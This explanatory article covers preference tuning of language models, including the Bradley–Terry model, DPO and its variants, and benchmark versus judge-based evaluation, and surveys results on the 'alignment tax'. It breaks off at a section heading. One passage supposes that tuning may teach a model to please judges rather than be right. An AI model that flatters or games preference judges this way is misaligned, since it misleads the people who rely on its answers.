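# Preference tuning of language models: why benchmark scores and preference ratings move apart

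## What are preference tuning, benchmarks and preference-based evaluations?

Preference tuning, also called preference optimisation, trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It makes answers like the better one more probable relative to answers like the worse one. Developers usually do this late in building a chatbot, after the model has learned from a very large body of text and from example answers.

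Developers test the tuned model in two ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems or multiple-choice exams; one that spans many subjects is called a multi-task benchmark. In a preference-based evaluation, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, much as in preference tuning. The two kinds of score often move differently after tuning, for reasons that depend on what the training rewards and what each test measures.

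### From raw text to a tuned model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The stages described below are those of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the version for ordinary chat.

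A model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It then trains the same way in two shorter stages. One uses 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and the other uses 50 billion tokens to get the model used to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in behaving like an assistant.

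Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that training by teaching the model to imitate example answers. In this case there were about 2.15 million prompts, and other language models wrote many of the answers. The Instruct model's SFT began from a sibling model that had already learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked chains of reasoning, according to the summary of the Olmo 3 stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

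Preference tuning comes next, on 259,922 prompts. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, supply much of the reward. Published scores for a finished model include the effects of this last stage, which is not preference tuning. To see what preference tuning did, one has to compare the checkpoints just before and just after it. The order of stages also varies across models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of another open model, Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before the preference stage, and of an Olmo 3 variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

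### What a preference pair contains

Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a user who wants a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows the rule throughout, while the rejected one, which opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", doesn't. Lambert produced both with the same model by including the rule in one request and leaving it out of the other.

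In the early work, people chose which answers were better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which ranged from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The Olmo 3 team used a much cheaper method for a large share of its preference pairs. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer, a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one, and the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better. A GPT model acting as judge supplied further pairs. The preferences used in preference tuning may therefore come from people, from a model acting as judge, or from an assumption about which model writes better answers.

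Lambert points out that the "chosen" label only means an answer was preferred to the other one in its pair, and both can be wrong. A mathematics solution with a clearer layout may well be chosen even if its total is wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the RLHF objective

Comparisons are awkward to train on directly, so most methods first assume that each answer has a hidden quality score, the reward, and that the better-scoring answer wins more often. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

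$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers y₁. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give y₁ a 50% chance of being preferred, a reward higher by 1 gives it 73%, and a reward higher by 2 gives it 88%.

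Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this to work in two steps. First, developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the choices in the data come out as probable as possible under the formula. Then they train the language model itself to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out this second objective, which one can write as:

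$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. The outer 𝔼 is an average over prompts from the data set 𝒟, and the inner 𝔼 is an average over answers that π generates. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the SFT model.

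KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Averaging the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from the tuned model gives an estimate of it. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and large when the tuned model often writes things the reference model would almost never write.

The number β sets the price of that movement. Its effect is easiest to see in the exact solution of the objective:

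$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model under the objective, π*, is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled according to its reward. The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by 1, that answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. A large β therefore keeps the model close to the reference model, while a small β lets a modest difference in reward change its behaviour almost completely.

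Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model could end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

### Direct preference optimisation and its relatives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of the Olmo 3 preference stage, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The trick is to read the solution above backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

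$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that needs nothing beyond the pairs and the two models:

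$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{+},y^{-})\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is y⁺, the rejected one is y⁻, and 𝒟 is now the set of preference pairs. The difference in the inner square brackets is the preference margin, which is how much more the tuned model has raised the chosen answer's log-probability than the rejected one's, relative to the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, a margin of 10 gives the recorded choice a probability of 73% and lowers the loss to about 0.31. With β = 1, a margin of 1 gives the same probability and loss. A smaller β therefore requires a larger move away from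 the reference model to reach the same loss.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, not on the probability of the chosen answer by itself, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster. Lambert derives this from the formula in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject. Ordinary DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas in RLHF the model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them.

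Several other methods come up in the experiments on preference tuning:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the classic reinforcement-learning algorithm for the second step of RLHF. It limits the size of each update and, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, needs an additional "critic" model to estimate how much reward to expect.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the critic. It samples several answers to a prompt and rates each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation.
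- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs. In the method that *KTO* (2024) introduces, each answer carries a label of its own, desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) merges SFT and preference tuning into one stage and has no reference model. Its loss adds a term for the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one to the usual imitation loss.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which removes a direct effect of length, and sets a target for how far the chosen answer should lead.

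PPO and GRPO work with rewards from any source. Developers use them with both reward models and automatic checks of correctness, so the algorithm alone is not enough to tell whether a model learned from preferences.

### Tests with an answer key

The best-known multi-task benchmark is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with 14,079 questions in the test set. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, with four options including the correct answer, 76. In the original procedure, the tester counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write one. Because each question has four options, random guessing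 scores 25% on average.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies for 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person eats. The model writes out a solution, but only the final number (6) counts, so it gets full marks for reaching 6 by muddled reasoning and none for sound reasoning with a slip at the end.

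IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines 25 types of these instructions, including minimum lengths and keywords that must appear a set number of times. The goldfish poem's rule about the letter g is this kind of instruction. The set has 541 prompts and is scored purely by rules, as *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes, so the score would not measure the poem's quality.

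*TruthfulQA* (2021) presents 817 questions, in 38 categories, to which a popular answer is false. Testers can score free-form answers by hand or with a trained model, or use a multiple-choice version. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the multiple-choice version and includes an item on whether tap water is safe to drink, where the correct option is that it depends on where you are.

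Older benchmarks leave strong models little room to improve. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scored 86.4%, close to the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for human experts. Ettinger and colleagues therefore report harder tests alongside MMLU: GPQA (graduate-level science), AIME (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFBench. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists IFBench, FollowBench and ComplexBench among the successors to IFEval that use more varied or more complicated constraints. The Olmo 3 team used IFEval during development and kept IFBench as an unseen test.

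### Tests that ask which answer is better

An answer key doesn't work for grading career advice or a short story, so preference-based evaluations use a judge instead. Because human judges are slow and expensive, the judge is often another language model, called an LLM judge. The main result is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats that of a stated opponent.

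AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, an example of the style adjustments discussed in a later section. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, which are more technical, and uses an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard's procedure: the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two candidates on a five-point scale, once in each order to cancel any advantage from being shown first. A Bradley–Terry model turns the resulting 1,000 judgements into a score. In MT-Bench, the judge instead grades one answer at a time from 1 to 10. It still belongs in this family because its score depends largely on the judge's opinion.

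Public arenas use people as judges. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site ranks the models based on these votes.

| Test | What counts | Who or what decides | Items | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter of the right option | Answer key | 14,079 | None |
| GSM8K | Final number | Answer key | About 1,000 | None |
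| IFEval | Obedience to checkable instructions | Program | 541 | None |
| TruthfulQA | Truth of the answer or option | Answer key, people or a trained model | 817 | None |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Which answer is better | GPT-4 Turbo | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | Which answer is better | GPT-4 Turbo | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| MT-Bench | Grade from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | 80 | None |
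| Public arena | Which answer is better | Visitors to the site | No fixed number | Another anonymous model |

Arena ratings use the chess rating convention, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points then gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, leaving ties aside. The lower-rated model still wins more than a third of the time, even though a 100-point gap looks decisive on a leaderboard. This is the same Bradley–Terry model in different units, with 100 points equal to a reward difference of about 0.58.

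Feuer and colleagues point out that evaluating models with a judge requires someone to pick the judge, write its instructions and, in most cases, choose the opponent model, and that each choice can alter the score. The opponent matters because preferences may be circular, with model A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A ranking that gives each model a single reward number cannot represent such a cycle.

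### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the prompts, answers or judgements used in training and those used in testing. Any of the three can change without the others.

Prompts change when a model is used on a topic or task that its preference pairs did not cover. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested several such cases on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one, the preferences concern answers on a Reddit forum for engineering questions, and the test prompts come from a Reddit forum about cooking. The format is the same, and the aim is still a helpful answer. A larger change, from summaries of informal Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, alters the subject and, to some degree, what makes a summary good.

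Tuning changes what the model writes, so its answers can shift even when the prompts stay the same. After enough training, the answers no longer resemble those in the preference pairs, and the reward model has to score a kind of text it wasn't trained on. DPO has a related weakness because a fixed set of pairs contains no judgements of answers that the model began to produce only later.

Besides the KL penalty, another defence is on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. Meng and colleagues used partly on-policy data to train instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models. For each prompt, they sampled five answers from the model, scored them with a ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. They did this only once, before training, so the pairs matched the initial model but became less representative as the model changed.

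Third, the criterion changes. Rhythm, charm and imagery may all affect a judge's verdict on two poems written for the goldfish prompt, while an IFEval-style program checks only the first letters of the sentences. Training on the judge's verdicts could therefore make the poems more charming without changing the program's score.

Win rates and MMLU scores differ in both the prompts and the scoring criterion. A typical AlpacaEval prompt is an open request that the model answers in free text, and a judge picks the reply it rates higher. An MMLU prompt is an exam question with four options, scored against an answer key. Tone, layout and thoroughness can all sway a judge, but they cannot directly earn points on MMLU. If a model's win rate rises after preference tuning and its MMLU score falls, we cannot tell from those two numbers alone whether the training failed to carry over to exam questions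 or taught the model to please rather than to be right. To distinguish these explanations, we need to change fewer things at a time, for example by comparing engineering and cooking questions under the same judge, or by scoring a single set of answers with both a judge and a program.

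## What happens to benchmark scores when a model is tuned on preferences?

Preference tuning has lowered benchmark scores in some experiments and raised them in others, sometimes for the same starting model. Most of the before-and-after measurements come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though research on the subject began with much larger models.

### The alignment tax

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 with RLHF to make InstructGPT. With both models at 175 billion parameters, their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The contractors also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-sized GPT-3.

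On several public benchmarks, however, the models scored lower than GPT-3 after RLHF. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene; and on a test of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to keep using unaligned but more capable models.

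Mixing ordinary pretraining into the preference tuning reduced the drop in benchmark scores. The model kept training on next-token prediction while it learned from the reward model. This raised scores on all the affected benchmarks without making the contractors like the answers any less. HellaSwag ended up above GPT-3's level, although DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below it. A heavier KL penalty worked less well, because the reward fell significantly and DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. At least part of the drop therefore came from the training recipe and wasn't necessary to please the contractors. The comparison with GPT-3 also covers all training after pretraining, including SFT, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

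The contractors did not favor models trained for benchmarks either. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. The FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons against their SFT model and the T0 version won 27%, while InstructGPT won 73%.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) soon reported more encouraging results. It found that RLHF improved performance on almost all of its language benchmarks and was compatible with training for special skills such as Python programming. Feuer and colleagues later described the paper as finding losses only in small models. If that pattern held generally, the losses would disappear as models grew.

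### Knowledge

Feuer and colleagues found a small but consistent loss of knowledge when they tested the preference stage by itself. Their test, SOS-Bench (for "Substance Outweighs Style"), combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into three scores. Of its 152,380 questions, about 129,000 concern safety, 22,550 fall under "world knowledge" and only 740 test instruction following. They applied DPO to three SFT models, each trained on a different set of example answers. For this they used UltraFeedback, a public data set of AI-judged answers, which added about 60,000 examples. They do not name the base model with these results, but they mostly use Llama 3 8B in the paper's other experiments.

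| SFT data | World knowledge (±0.5) | Instruction following | Safety (±0.3) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 (±3.6) | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 (±3.4) | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 (±3.5) | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Each cell gives the score before and after DPO, and the error bars are 95% confidence intervals. World knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three models, while their Arena-Hard win rates rose. The Magpie model more than doubled its win rate and lost about 8% of its knowledge score. Both before and after DPO, the Tulu model had the best score on all three SOS-Bench measures and the lowest Arena-Hard win rate.

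The "world knowledge" questions also test reasoning. More than half come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and nearly a third from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The rest include mathematics and code, so a fall of 1.8 points could reflect worse reasoning as easily as forgotten facts. Two figures for the UltraChat model are inconsistent within the paper. Another table gives its Arena-Hard score before DPO as 4.4 and its safety score afterwards as 46.8. The knowledge figures are the same in both places.

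Scores on MMLU itself fell by a similar amount in an earlier experiment. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B that scored 60.9% and trained it on UltraFeedback using DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO. IPO aims for a fixed preference margin, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a larger one. CPO drops the reference model and adds an imitation loss on the chosen answer. All four methods lowered the score, to between 59.1% and 59.9%.

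Two later papers ran plain DPO on models already tuned for chat, as a baseline for their own methods. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used HH-RLHF, the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They trained separately on about 44,000 helpfulness pairs and about 43,000 harmlessness pairs. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had each model write eight answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, then paired the answers that a reward model rated best and worst, so the data were on-policy, at least at the start of training.

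| Starting model | Preference pairs | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Preference measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 68.8 → 66.2 | 84.9 → 76.3 | 80.6 → 70.7 | Accuracy 61.6 → 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 68.8 → 65.7 | 84.9 → 76.6 | 80.6 → 74.1 | Accuracy 45.3 → 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 73.5 → 73.0 | 84.1 → 83.9 | 76.4 → 70.4 | Accuracy 62.8 → 66.2 |
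| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 73.5 → 73.0 | 84.1 → 80.7 | 76.4 → 73.5 | Accuracy 44.1 → 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Model's own answers | 62.4 → 62.7 | 73.4 → 75.5 | 70.4 → 77.0 | Arena-Hard 10.2 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Model's own answers | 71.8 → 71.9 | 81.7 → 71.3 | 73.5 → 73.2 | Arena-Hard 42.9 → 45.5 |

The last column mixes two measures. Preference accuracy, which Kim and colleagues used, is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It doesn't involve judging new answers from the tuned model, so a gain of 3.8 points doesn't measure how often people would prefer them. Arena-Hard, the other measure, does compare new answers. Scores for the same Qwen model before training also differ by two or three points between the papers, so a change is meaningful only within a row.

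On MMLU, the Llama 3.1 model lost about three points and the other models' scores barely changed. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, where Llama 3.1 lost two to four points and Qwen lost at most 0.8. On GPQA's graduate-level questions, Lan and colleagues found that Llama 3's score fell from 30.2% to 27.5%, while Qwen's rose from 31.5% to 32.0%.

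### Mathematics

GSM8K scores changed much more, and in both directions. Llama 3.1's score fell by more than eight points after tuning on either half of HH-RLHF, while Llama 3's rose by two after DPO on its own answers.

The Qwen results are the hardest to reconcile. DPO on human comparisons about helpfulness left the model's GSM8K score almost unchanged, but DPO on pairs of its own answers lowered it by more than ten points. Lan and colleagues also tried an iterative form of DPO, which splits the prompts into three parts and collects new answers from the current model before training on each part. Qwen's score still fell, from 81.7% to 73.2%, while Llama 3's rose from 73.4% to 81.3% with the same method.

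A larger gain in preference scores did not bring a larger loss in mathematics. After ordinary DPO, Llama 3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.9% to 22.5%, and its GSM8K score also went up. Qwen's win rate rose only from 27.0% to 32.0%, but its GSM8K score fell sharply. If tuning simply traded mathematical ability for appeal, we would expect Llama 3 to have lost more than Qwen.

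Saeidi and colleagues also concluded that preference tuning helps with mathematical problems, and found that KTO performed best of their four methods on GSM8K. On reasoning tasks, they saw little difference between the tuned models and the SFT model. The Mistral model's MMLU score fell under the same kind of training that, by their account, improved its arithmetic.

A drop on GSM8K doesn't always mean a model has become worse at mathematics, because a change in answer style can interfere with the scoring, as a later section explains.

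### Code

The evidence on code is more limited. Kim and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks graded by automatic tests. Llama 3.1 fell from 66.5% to 62.8% after training on helpfulness and to 61.0% after training on harmlessness. Qwen fell from 84.1% to 79.3% after training on helpfulness and did not change after training on harmlessness.

On a test this small, those losses amount to six, nine and eight tasks. Three scores fell and none rose, which suggests some real damage, but any one of the drops could be due to chance. SOS-Bench doesn't resolve the question because it has only 130 coding questions and includes them in its knowledge score. Feuer and colleagues did report separate coding averages for a different set of models, but with error bars as wide as ±6.9 points.

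Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it more reliably than GPT-3, even though code made up a tiny part of its tuning data. They gave a handful of examples but did not measure the difference.

### Instruction following

InstructGPT was tuned on preferences to make it better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors judged that it obeyed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3, though it still struggled when a prompt contained several constraints.

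Results were worse on IFEval. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the score fell all four times, by between 2.8 and 9.9 points. In both models, it fell further after tuning on the pairs about helpfulness than on the pairs about harmlessness. People who compare two conversational replies for helpfulness evidently don't select for what IFEval checks.

Lan and colleagues found no such loss. Llama 3 gained 6.6 points after DPO on its own answers, and Qwen stayed level. The scores of the three SOS-Bench models changed by two points or less, well within the error bars of about 3.5 points on a test with 740 questions. Across these experiments, DPO improved the ability to follow checkable instructions in some cases, reduced it in others and left it unchanged in the rest, and the largest single change was a loss.

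### Truthfulness

On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a passage, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 41% of GPT-3's.

GPT-3 was easy to improve on because it had never learned to behave as an assistant. Preference tuning has smaller and less consistent effects on models that have already learned this. In Lan and colleagues' tests, ordinary DPO lowered Llama 3's TruthfulQA score from 53.7% to 51.5%, but iterative DPO raised it to 60.7%. Qwen started at 56.4% and stayed within a point of that under both. Saeidi and colleagues saw better truthfulness when they applied preference tuning to a model its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Truthfulness was the only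 area where that choice of starting model made a notable difference.

### A comparison with equally trained models

OpenAI reported one of the clearest cases of good behaviour and ability rising together, though with a different kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations that test traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, and rewarded a model for showing those traits. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement-learning data. A second model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on standard data.

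The model with the trait data did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users. It also scored higher on tests of ability, with 76.2% against 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of realistic software tasks. Its leads in competition mathematics (71.0% against 66.2%) and instruction following (17.6% against 16.4%) could easily be due to chance.

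These figures compare two trained models with each other, whereas the DPO results compare one model before and after training. The gap between the two OpenAI models would look the same whether both had improved on their common starting point or both had got worse. The rewards also came from criteria written for each conversation, not from preference pairs. Jagadeesh and colleagues do show that a developer can give up a twentieth of the usual training data to reward better behaviour without losing ability relative to the standard recipe. As a modest side effect, refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

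### What differs between the experiments

**Data and training settings.** Two of the experiments applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model lost six points on IFEval and almost nothing on GSM8K when trained on human comparisons about helpfulness, but ten points on GSM8K and almost nothing on IFEval when trained on pairs of its own answers. Which scores fall therefore doesn't depend on the model alone. The data are an obvious possible cause, but Kim and colleagues also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times as high as Lan and colleagues did, and went through their pairs three times. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two set-ups.

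HH-RLHF shows how much the circumstances matter. Bai and colleagues collected its comparisons during work that improved nearly all their benchmark scores. Four years later, tuning Llama 3.1 on the same comparisons lowered its scores on five benchmarks by an average of more than five points. The later work used DPO on a fixed set instead of RLHF with regular fresh feedback, and it started from a model that its developer had already tuned.

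Saeidi and colleagues also skipped SFT and applied the same four methods directly to the pretrained Mistral model. All four resulting models scored higher on MMLU (62.3% to 63.1%) than the SFT model (60.9%). The DPO model scored highest, but it and the IPO model did poorly on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. Much of the difference in MMLU scores between these models arose at the SFT stage, so someone who compared only a base model with a finished chatbot would wrongly attribute it to preference tuning.

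**The number of pairs.** Llama 3.1 needed little preference data to get most of the gain in preference accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained it on a random 5% of the helpfulness pairs, about 2,200 of them, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the full set. The average benchmark loss was 2.1 points instead of 5.4. For the harmlessness pairs, the small subset gave four fifths of the gain and a fifth of the loss. For Qwen, the random 5% gave roughly half of the gain and half of the loss. Saeidi and colleagues found that their Mistral models also reached their best MT-Bench scores with only 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 pairs. Selecting pairs carefully can reduce the losses further.

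**The method.** Feuer and colleagues compared five methods on their UltraChat model, which had a knowledge score of 23.2 before preference tuning.

| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | 21.7 | 39.6 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 15.7 |

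The three methods with the highest Arena-Hard scores have the lowest knowledge scores. That looks like a trade-off, though the differences among those three are within the margin of error. ORPO did not lower the model's knowledge score, but it lowered the safety score from 47.9 to 43.1. No method improved on the untuned model in every respect.

MaPPO, Lan and colleagues' method, is a counterexample to any fixed trade-off between benchmark scores and preference ratings. Ordinary DPO widens the gap between the likelihoods of the two answers in a pair, even when both are good. In one of their examples, a user asks how long a printer that produces 17 pages a minute will take to print 200 pages. Both answers correctly give 12 minutes, and a reward model rates them 0.95 and 0.91, but DPO made both far less likely. MaPPO multiplies the rejected answer's part of the loss by the difference between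 the two ratings, here 0.04, so the loss barely penalizes a rejected answer rated almost as high as the preferred one.

With the same pairs and the same Qwen model, this change raised the GSM8K score after training from 71.3% to 80.1%, close to the model's 81.7% before training. Most of Qwen's loss in mathematics therefore came from how DPO used the preferences. Qwen's Arena-Hard score also rose, from 45.5% to 59.2%. Llama 3 did better with MaPPO than with plain DPO on all six academic benchmarks that Lan and colleagues ran.

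MMLU scores moved by at most about three points in these DPO experiments, while GSM8K and IFEval scores moved by as much as ten. Kim and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions, such as those in MMLU, from the probabilities the model gave to the options, but had it write out its answers for GSM8K and IFEval. Preference tuning acts directly on what a model writes, so it is more likely to change a written answer, for better or worse, than to change which of four options gets the highest probability.

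The claim that preference tuning lowers benchmark scores only in small models remains largely untested in these newer experiments. Feuer and colleagues left model size to future work, and Kim and colleagues chose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters partly because of their computing budget. Lan and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but ran the academic benchmarks only on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. For the largest model, they published only preference-based scores. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 35.3% to 46.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 74.2% to 81.4%, but its MT-Bench grade fell from 8.89 to 8.47.

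## Do benchmark rankings and preference rankings agree?

Models that score higher on benchmarks usually win more preference comparisons too, but this doesn't imply that a change which raises one model's benchmark score will also raise its win rate. Only the claim about changes bears directly on preference tuning, though people often treat the two claims as the same.

Benchmark and preference scores can correlate strongly across models even when tuning moves them in opposite directions. In an invented example, three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark and 20, 40 and 60 on a preference test. Preference tuning then lowers each benchmark score by 1 point and raises each preference score by 15. Across all six versions, three before tuning and three after, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.90, where 1 would mean a perfect rising line and 0 no linear relation. The correlation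 is high because the 40-point benchmark gap between the weakest and strongest models outweighs the effect of tuning.

The same point in symbols: write a model's benchmark score as B = G + b and its preference score as P = G + p. G is general ability, which helps on both tests, while b and p are whatever helps on only one. If the three vary independently across models, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{corr}(B,P)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\sqrt{\big(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(b)\big)\big(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(p)\big)}}$$

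When the variance of G is nine times that of b and of p, the correlation between the two scores across models is 0.9. If tuning leaves G unchanged, the changes in a model's two scores are just the changes in b and p. We can't infer from the 0.9 whether those changes are correlated.

### Agreement across models

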